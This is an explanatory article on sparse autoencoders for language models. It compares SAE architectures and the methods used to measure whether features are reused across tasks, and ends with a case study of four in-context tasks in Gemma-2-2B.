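# Reuse of sparse autoencoder features across tasks and autoencoder architectures in language models

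## Sparse autoencoders and two kinds of feature reuse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each internal state of the model as a short list of active units, called features, from the thousands or millions it has available. Many features have a meaning that people can describe. For example, one is active on legal citations and another on Korean text. An SAE's full set of features is called its dictionary.

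Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become a standard tool of interpretability research, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) surveys 138 studies of them. In a typical study, researchers pick a task, look for the features that are active on it and try to explain them. How widely such an explanation applies depends on whether other tasks use the same features of that SAE, and whether an SAE with a different architecture finds the same features in the same model.

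### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in these terms. Early layers can use the stream to pass information to later ones. In two language models, *Talking Heads* traced layers that write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

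The activation at layer 12 is the value of this vector for one token after layer 12 has added its part. It includes everything added up to that point, while the output of a single attention or MLP block (the two kinds of component inside a layer) includes only that block's contribution. The vector has 512 numbers in the small model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

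The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more properties than that, each with its own direction, if the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up some of the others. But if only a few properties are present on any given token, interference is rare and tolerable. Superposition makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because each one takes part in many directions.

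Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation with one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour the mixed neuron even without superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with its individual coordinates. Either way, the search is for a set of directions, and there may be many more of them than dimensions.

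### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The encoder first computes one number per feature, the pre-activation:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

An activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x))$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from what survives:

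$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$, column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the feature's decoder direction. The feature is active on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$, and it then adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction. Ablating the feature means setting $f_i(x)$ to zero, which changes the reconstruction by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$. This change has the same direction on every token and varies only in size.

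Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second penalises having too much active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Some designs drop the second term, and some add the third, which revives dead features (those that have stopped firing). *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 90% of features in large SAEs died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in an SAE of 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

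This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, without reference to meaning or to any task. It does not guarantee that those parts are the ones the model itself uses. Many papers call an SAE's units "latents", while others call them "features". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that "latent" avoids assuming a match between these units and the model's own features, which is what the research is trying to establish.

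The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the typical range, because earlier work found the most interpretable features there. For a dictionary of about 65,000 features, an L0 of 65 means one feature in a thousand is active on an average token.

### Five ways to keep few features active

SAE architectures differ mainly in the choice of $\sigma$ and in the loss that goes with it.

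**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the original method, which Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues established for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activations, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$, so it pushes the SAE to use fewer features. But it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, which also pushes the SAE to underestimate how strongly each feature is active. L0 can't be set directly because it depends on the choice of $\lambda$. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports that its ReLU SAE had an L0 of 6.75 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 150.69 with $\lambda = 0.01$.

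**TopK.** For each token, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied this rule to language models in 2024, building on the k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The rule also applies a ReLU in case one of the top $k$ values is negative, but Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) explain in *AbsTopK* that this rarely matters when $k$ is small relative to the number of features. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to describe.

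**BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the budget from the token to the batch, the group of tokens that the SAE processes together in training. For $n$ tokens it keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations wherever they fall, so the average is still $k$ but single tokens can differ a great deal. In one of their SAEs some tokens had a single active feature and others more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries almost no information, sat at the low end. A batch is an awkward thing to depend on once training is over, because a token's features would then change with its neighbours. At inference the SAE therefore uses a fixed threshold $\theta$, the average over many batches of the smallest activation that survived:

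$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{z_{i,j} : z_{i,j} > 0\}\big]$$

where $z_{i,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $i$. Anything below $\theta$ becomes zero.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the **JumpReLU** SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The pre-activation of an absent feature tends to be low but is not always negative, and the threshold is meant to remove the small positive values. A plain ReLU can remove them only if all pre-activations are shifted down, which understates the activations of features that are present. The sparsity penalty is the number of active features, $S(f) = \|f\|_0$. This count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold. The level of sparsity still depends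 on tuning $\lambda$.

A BatchTopK SAE with a fixed threshold is a JumpReLU SAE whose features all share one threshold, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) converts its BatchTopK SAEs to JumpReLU SAEs this way. The two designs are trained differently, but *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found them roughly equal in quality on artificial data with known features.

**Matryoshka BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the BatchTopK rule and changed the loss. Their target was a fault called absorption. Suppose one feature stands for female names and another for the name "Lily". On "Lily" the SAE can save an active feature by letting the specific one do both jobs, and the general feature then stands for all female names except Lily. To prevent this, the Matryoshka loss fixes a series of nested dictionary sizes $\mathcal{M}$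 and requires the first $m$ features to rebuild the activation alone, for every $m$ in the series:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The earliest features in the list cannot rely on the more specific ones that come later, so they tend to be general. According to figures collected by Shi and colleagues, this cut absorption on a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05 but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

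Some SAEs fit more than one of these labels. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, combines JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained are more convenient for comparing designs. They trained over 200 SAEs in seven architectures, including the five above, and those for Gemma-2-2B all read the residual stream at layer 12.

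### The rules on two tokens

In this example, an SAE with four features processes a batch of two tokens. The pre-activations are (5, 4, 3, 0.5) on the first token and (2, 1, 0.4, 0.2) on the second, and $k = 2$. For JumpReLU, the four features have learned the thresholds 1, 4.5, 1 and 0.1.

| Rule | Kept on the first token | Kept on the second token | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 4 |
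| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 5, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.2 | 2.5 |

BatchTopK keeps four values across the two tokens, and the four largest of the eight are 5, 4, 3 and 2. If the second token were batched with a copy of itself, it would keep both its 2 and its 1. The fixed threshold removes this dependence on the rest of the batch. Estimated from this one batch, $\theta$ would be 2, and the second token would keep only its 2 whatever other tokens were in its batch. Matryoshka BatchTopK keeps the same values as BatchTopK, but with nested sizes of two and four, its loss would also include the error in reconstructing the first token from only the first two features, whose values are 5 and 4. JumpReLU drops a 4 and keeps a 0.2 because it compares each value only with its own feature's threshold.

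The ReLU row somewhat understates how sparse a trained ReLU SAE is, because the penalty pushes most pre-activations below zero during training. The sparsity rule also shapes the encoder and decoder weights during training, so two architectures can learn different features as well as different cut-offs. Even with identical weights, the rule affects which features the tokens appear to share. They share features 1 and 2 under TopK, but only feature 1 under BatchTopK.

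### Reuse across tasks and agreement between dictionaries

Reuse across tasks is measured within one dictionary. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a copying task and a translation task, and passes both sets of activations through the same SAE. Feature 812 has the same encoder weights and decoder direction in both runs, so its index refers to the same feature in each. The researcher can list the indices that each task uses and measure the overlap, for example by dividing the number of indices on both lists by the number on either (the intersection over union, or IoU). The researcher must still decide when a task "uses" a feature and how much overlap would arise by chance.

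Comparing features between dictionaries is a different problem, because an index in one dictionary doesn't correspond to the same index in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate this with a shuffled SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Randomly reordering the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, along with their biases, and rearranging the columns of its decoder to match leaves its function and features unchanged, but feature 812 may become feature 30,415. Comparing the original and shuffled SAEs by index would therefore find almost no agreement. Two separately trained SAEs start from different random weights, so even if they learned the same features, they would store them in different orders. Researchers first have to pair each feature with its closest counterpart, using a measure of similarity such as the angle between decoder directions, and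 then decide how close a pair must be to count as the same feature.

Whether features are reused across tasks does not determine whether they are reused across SAE architectures, or vice versa. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for punctuation, while another has separate features for commas and question marks. A task full of lists and a task full of questions would then share a feature in the first SAE but not in the second, even though the model's computation is the same in both cases. The overlap measured between tasks therefore depends partly on the SAE used.

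Interpreting a feature takes work, and the interpretation is useful on a new task only if the feature appears there and plays the same role. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning. This caution is warranted because a feature's effect can depend on the prompt. Ablating a feature always changes the reconstruction along the same direction, but the later layers process that change together with the rest of the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features in many contexts and found that few had one consistent effect on the model's output. A feature that helps to copy a word, for example, might promote "apple" in one prompt and "ring" in the next. Its role could still be the same in both, so a test of whether a feature plays the same role has to examine what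 it contributes to the task as well as which words it promotes.

Agreement between dictionaries matters for a more ambitious use of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking safety properties against the list, such as that the model will never lie. This seems to require a single correct list that any good SAE would find. If the list changes with the architecture, or even with the random starting weights, a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because another SAE trained on the same activations might have found it.

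## How overlap between tasks is measured

To measure how many SAE features two tasks share, a researcher first chooses the tokens at which to read the SAE and a rule for assigning features to each task. These choices can affect the measured overlap more than the tasks do. The researcher then counts the features assigned to both tasks and compares that count with what chance or ordinary text would produce. Finally, the researcher ablates the shared features to test whether they matter for the model's answers.

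### Which tokens to read

An SAE produces a new list of active features at every token, so a task has no single natural list. Hoang and colleagues use only the features active at the last token before the model's answer, where the model must combine what it needs to predict the next word. But the last token is often the same in every prompt. If two tasks both use prompts that end in "A:", features that respond to a colon after a capital letter will appear in both lists.

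Another option is to take each feature's highest activation anywhere in a passage, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* This catches features wherever they fire, but a single word is enough to trigger one.

The loosest way to define the set of features a task uses is to include every feature that fires on any token of any prompt. If tokens were independent, a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would have a $0.999^{10{,}000}$ chance, or about 1 in 20,000, of not firing in 10,000 tokens. Features vary a lot in frequency, and many are much rarer than this. But the set still grows with the amount of text, so a comparison needs similar numbers of tokens from each task.

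### Rules that assign features to a task

**Activation frequency** is the simplest rule. It keeps features that are active on at least a set share of a task's prompts, and Hoang and colleagues set that share at 90%. A high threshold removes features for particular words, because a feature for apples is inactive on prompts without apples. Features for layout and punctuation easily meet the threshold. The rule misses features that the task uses on only some prompts, and absorption can also hide general features. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. A task that used words from that 5% would appear not to use the feature.

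Many researchers instead look for features that are more active on the task than on other text. Ma and colleagues did this for reasoning, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{task}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Researchers took the 100 features with the highest $d$ and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each one into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of these supposed reasoning features. So selecting features by high $d$ removes those that are equally active everywhere, but favours those that respond to stock words such as "wait", which are common in written-out reasoning. Two datasets in the same style could share such features even if the model solved their problems in different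 ways.

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this from SAEs with an L1 penalty. In their simplified model, an activation has one fixed cue direction plus variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The penalty shrinks every coordinate by the same amount and sets any coordinate smaller than that amount to zero. As $k$ grows, the variation keeps its total size but each coordinate gets smaller, until the penalty zeroes nearly all of them. The cue survives because it is concentrated in one direction. The model assumes that the decoder already has the right directions, so it illustrates a bias but doesn't prove that trained SAEs have it.

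**Attribution** estimates how much each feature affects the output. The researcher pairs a prompt $p$ with an altered prompt $p'$ that has a different answer. If $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, the basic score is

$$s_i = \big(f_i(p') - f_i(p)\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}$$

The score of feature $i$ approximates the change in $L$ from giving the feature its activation on the altered prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even for an important feature. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero. In Gemma-2-2B, with one SAE at each of 26 layers, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features had a nonzero score on a given example.

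Li and Subramani then keep the top 10% of scored features on each example and assign a feature to the task if it is kept on at least half the examples. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. They assigned 256 features to this task, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% instead cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. Selecting task features by recurrence can therefore miss the features that produce the answer.

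Measured overlap can depend on whether features are ranked by activation or by attribution. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports substantially less overlap between languages when ranking by attribution than by activation frequency. This fits with *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which distinguishes features that track a concept in the input from features that push the output towards it. Features of the first kind were relatively poor at changing the model's output, even when they looked relevant.

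A **learned mask** selects a whole set of features at once. Each feature gets an on-off switch, and training adjusts the switches so that copying the selected features from one prompt to another changes one fact and leaves others alone. Karvonen and colleagues include this test for factual recall, with edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. A mask can find features that work only in combination. But if two features carry the same information, the mask may keep either one, and a feature's presence in the mask doesn't show that it matters by itself.

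One way to measure overlap is to train a linear model for each task to predict a label from the feature activations, keep the features with the largest weights, and compare the resulting sets. These features help predict the label, but the language model may not use them to produce its answer. If two features are nearly interchangeable, a predictor with a sparsity penalty may keep one for the first task and the other for the second. Neither feature would then count toward the measured overlap, even though both were active in both tasks.

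The rule for choosing a task's set of units can affect the set more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods, using attention heads and MLP blocks as the units. The two methods' sets for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while under one of the methods, the sets for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. It would therefore be risky to attribute the whole difference between a set chosen by frequency and one chosen by a mask to the tasks.

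### IoU and the overlap coefficient

Let $A$ and $B$ be the feature sets of two tasks. The two common measures of overlap are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{overlap coefficient} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Suppose $A$ has 20 features and $B$ has 80. Even if all 20 features of $A$ are also in $B$, the IoU is 20/80, or 0.25. In general, the IoU can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. A low IoU may therefore mean only that one task has many more features than the other.

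The overlap coefficient is 1 when one task's features are a subset of another's, so it detects subsets better than the Jaccard index does. But it can be high simply because one set is very large, since a very large set is likely to contain most of any small one. It also changes sharply when the smaller set has few features. With four features, one more match raises the coefficient by 0.25. Both measures are easier to interpret alongside the set sizes and the number of shared features.

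If the two sets were random draws from a dictionary of $m$ features, the expected number in common would be

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{m} = \frac{20 \times 80}{65{,}536} \approx 0.024$$

Even one shared feature would be unusual, and five would be about 200 times the expected number. But this calculation assumes that every feature is equally likely to be selected, and some are active far more often than others.

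*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE that several language models share, and compares the 32 most active features in two models at matching positions in a text. The average intersection over union (IoU) is about 0.6 for every pair of models, against roughly 0.001 for random overlap. This rules out coincidence, but some of the overlap could still come from features that are among the top 32 in almost any text. Comparing mismatched positions could test this.

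Measuring feature overlap among examples of the same task helps show how high overlap between tasks could reasonably be. Li and Subramani calculated the share of each example's selected features that belonged to the task's set. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the average over six tasks was 17.3%. It was 41% for addition but only 2% to 5% for Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. If examples of one task share so few features, low overlap with another task is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

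### Saturation

An IoU of 0.9 can be almost uninformative if the sets contain nearly all of the available features. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) studied a system in which two vision-language models send each other vectors instead of text. They trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 features on these vectors and recorded which features were active on each of nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, medicine and code. The average IoU over the 36 pairs of tasks was 0.906, ranging from 0.878 to 0.922.

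However, only 50 of the 4,096 features ever fired. In a separate analysis of 50 messages, Wu and Zhu counted 47 active features. If each task's set also had 47 of the 50, each would leave out just three. Two such sets must share at least 44 features, so their IoU could not be lower than 44/50, or 0.88. For two random sets of this size, the expected number of shared features is $47 \times 47 / 50 = 44.2$, which gives

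$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{44.2}{94 - 44.2} \approx 0.89$$

The chance baseline should use random sets drawn only from the features that could have been selected. The observed IoU of 0.906 is barely above that baseline. If the random sets were drawn from all 4,096 features, their IoU would be about 0.006, and the same result would look about 150 times the chance level.

The individual pairs also look much like saturation. The highest overlap is between GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval+ (programming problems), at 0.922. The easy and hard halves of one science exam, ARC, overlap slightly less, at 0.913. All eight of the lowest values involve AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 90 messages, compared with 1,800 for GSM8K. A smaller sample is less likely to activate the rarer features.

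Wu and Zhu write that saturation and unequal samples may have inflated the overlap they found. They say that only comparisons with random sets of the same size, combined with measures that account for frequency, could establish that meaning is shared. They also doubt that 50 is the true size of the system's vocabulary. The number stayed at 50 when they varied the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 features, which is consistent with a compact code, but also with messages that vary in only a few dimensions or a failure of SAE training.

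### Dense features

Dense features cause a milder form of the same problem. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines them as features active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others respond to broad classes of word, affect how certain the model is about the next token, or promote tokens that begin with a given letter. Layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B has 21 dense features of this last kind, which make up 20% of all its dense features. This implies a total of about a hundred, more than many task feature sets contain.

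A rule that selects features by how often they are active will easily select commonly active features for any task. A feature that is active on 30% of ordinary tokens may be active on 100% of final tokens if every prompt is long and ends in the same word. The rule would then count the feature as used by two unrelated tasks if both had prompts of this kind.

Features that also pass the threshold on unrelated text can inflate the measured overlap between tasks. To find them, the researcher applies the same rule to ordinary passages, cut at the same kind of token and to a similar length, and records which features pass. Suppose two tasks have 20 features each and share 10, for an intersection over union (IoU) of 10/30, or 0.33. If eight of the shared features also pass on unrelated text, removing them leaves 12 features per task, two of them shared, and the IoU falls to 2/22, or 0.09.

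Dense features are still worth including in the analysis. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training, although Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them. A task may well depend on a dense feature. The control shows only that a dense feature's presence on the list is not evidence of a link between two particular tasks, so it makes sense to report the overlap with and without dense features.

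Dense features can also make overlap look too small. They tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, which together represent one axis. If one task activates the positive member of a pair and another activates the negative, the IoU counts them as different features even though both tasks use the same axis.

Even when the same dense feature is active in two texts, it may stand for different things. One pair of dense features at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and had a language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

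### Random dictionaries as a control

Even after dense features are removed, the remaining overlap may have nothing to do with the SAE's training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that had partly random weights. The first kept its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and the second kept its random encoder weights fixed. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

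They summarise the results as near ties: 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with a learned mask. The individual scores are less even. These are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
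|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on everything. Over several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at predicting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its features have plenty of room to learn. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Still, the fully frozen versions score high enough to cast doubt on these tests as proof of meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size is partly responsible, because among tens of thousands of random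 features some will match a given concept by chance.

Their tests did not measure overlap between tasks, but the frozen encoder would be a good control for it because the encoder determines which features are active. If two tasks produce similar activations, perhaps because their prompts have the same format, any fixed set of directions will respond to them similarly. With random encoder directions and a threshold that each activation exceeds for one feature in a thousand, two unrelated activations would have an IoU of about 0.0005. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would have an IoU of roughly 0.28, even though none of the features were learned.

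The useful comparison is between the overlap in a trained SAE and that in a frozen-encoder SAE with the same size and L0, using the same prompts and selection rule. If the two are equal, the overlap reflects the similarity of the activations and gives no extra support to the learned features. The tasks might still share a computation that makes their activations similar, but the SAE would not have revealed it.

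### Ablating the shared features

Overlap shows that features are active or influential in two tasks. To test whether performance depends on these features, researchers ablate them and measure the drop in accuracy. Hoang and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so that the only change is the missing features. They also ablate random sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength, and compare the drops. Without that matching, ablating a set of strong features could lower accuracy more than ablating a random set because it removes more of the activation.

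Testing whether tasks share features also requires ablating one task's features while the model performs another. Li and Subramani measure the accuracy lost on a task when they ablate its own set, then subtract the average loss on that task when they ablate other tasks' sets. They call the difference the specificity gap. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy. Ablating a task's own features removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the original accuracy on a multiple-choice colour task and the two science tasks. Ablating another task's features reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31%. There was no gap for attention heads and MLP blocks in the same model.

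These results suggest that SAE features are fairly specific to their tasks, but the 26% to 31% could come from either shared features or general damage. A sharper test is to ablate the features in both sets separately from those in only one. Li and Subramani did this for attention heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Ablating the unshared components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

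Setting a usually inactive feature to zero restores its normal state, but setting a dense feature to zero may create an activation that rarely occurs in the model. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on model components and neurons using the average activation instead of zero and reached the same conclusions. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish whether zero is a suitable value for dense SAE features.

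Even a large drop in performance on both tasks does not show what the shared features do. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six of their tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three attention heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, a general behavior that is not specific to addition or science questions. Shared SAE features could be equally general. Ablating them on a third, unrelated task would help test this, because removing features that specifically link the first two tasks should reduce performance much less there.

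## Copying, label lookup, rule completion and translation in Gemma-2-2B

In work published in July 2026, Hoang and colleagues measured how much several in-context tasks share features in three SAEs of different architectures, all trained on the same layer of one model. In an in-context task, the prompt supplies the rule or mapping the model has to follow. The results show how much the tasks overlap within each SAE, but not whether the shared features are the same across SAEs, because Hoang and colleagues did not match features between them.

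### The tasks

The copying, word content and translation tasks come from *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), a study of how language models learn from a prompt. Hoang and colleagues adapted PrOntoQA, a reasoning test that Saparov and He published in 2023.

In literal sequence copying, the prompt is a string of random words in which one short sequence appears twice. One prompt contains "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", continues with other words, and ends with "attorney impair georgia all berry". The right answer is "enlarged". The words are unrelated in meaning, so the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copy the word that followed it, which researchers call induction.

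In the word content task, the prompt attaches labels to sets of trigger words. For example, a list that contains "produce" and "smell" gets the label "find", and one that contains "names" and "drop" gets the label "our". Given the list "agreed age miscellaneous reduced might meantime force smell produce", the model should then answer "find", because the list contains "smell" and "produce". The other seven words are distractors.

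PrOntoQA uses invented categories, so a model has to get the link between them from the prompt rather than from stored knowledge. A worked example is "Sam is a storpist. Every storpist is a stopin. Sam is a", with the answer "stopin". The query uses a new name, "Siomdu is a storpist. Every storpist is a", and the answer is again "stopin".

In the token translation task, the prompt contains an instruction, such as to translate English words into German, and a few example pairs, such as "chair" and "Stuhl". The model then has to give the German word for "apple", which is "Apfel".

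Copying, word content and PrOntoQA are similar in that the answer always appears in the prompt. In the PrOntoQA example, the words "Every storpist is a" have already appeared once, followed by "stopin", so the model could copy the answer without applying a rule to Siomdu. In the translation example, "Apfel" does not appear in the prompt. The model can infer from the examples what kind of answer to give, but it must already know the German word. If the shared features only found and copied earlier words, translation should use few of them.

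### Selecting features that are almost always active

For each task, Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families of 50 queries each. The queries in a family share a template, a set of worked examples or a mapping, but require different completions. The researchers kept only examples with a one-token answer that Gemma-2-2B got right.

They then encoded the residual stream after layer 12 with a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, each with 65,536 features. All three come from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

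A feature is included in a task's set if it meets two conditions at the last token before the answer. It must be active, meaning its activation is above zero, on at least 90% of all examples, and also on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families (45 of 50 queries in 900 of 1,000 families). This rule excludes features for particular words and particular mappings. For example, a feature for German would be excluded from the translation set if more than a tenth of the families used other languages and left it inactive.

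Very few of the 65,536 features pass:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word content | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |

The tasks rank in the same order by set size in all three SAEs, with copying smallest and PrOntoQA largest. This may be because the prompts differ in how much fixed text they have near the end. Every PrOntoQA query ends with the same few words and "A:", while a copying prompt ends with an arbitrary sequence. Set size may therefore reflect the template as much as the model's computation.

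The examples also include only correct answers. Comparing them with the model's mistakes would have helped, because a feature that is just as active when the model fails is less likely to cause its successes.

### Recovering the number of shared features

Hoang and colleagues report a highest IoU of 0.40 in the TopK SAE, between copying and word content. In the Matryoshka SAE, word content has an IoU of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with PrOntoQA. The highest value in the ReLU SAE is 0.13, between word content and PrOntoQA. Hoang and colleagues take these results as evidence that a compact group of features serves several in-context tasks, and that TopK and Matryoshka SAEs show more of this reuse than ReLU SAEs.

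Because the set sizes are known, each ratio reveals how many features the two tasks share. If sets $A$ and $B$ share $s$ features, their union has $|A| + |B| - s$, so

$$s = \frac{\text{IoU}\,(|A| + |B|)}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

For copying and word content in the TopK SAE this gives $0.40 \times 14 / 1.40 = 4$. The other ratios also point to a single whole number:

| SAE | Tasks | Set sizes | Shared features | IoU | Highest possible IoU | Overlap coefficient |
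|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Copying, word content | 5 and 9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | Word content, translation | 14 and 16 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka | Word content, PrOntoQA | 14 and 20 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| ReLU | Word content, PrOntoQA | 25 and 78 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

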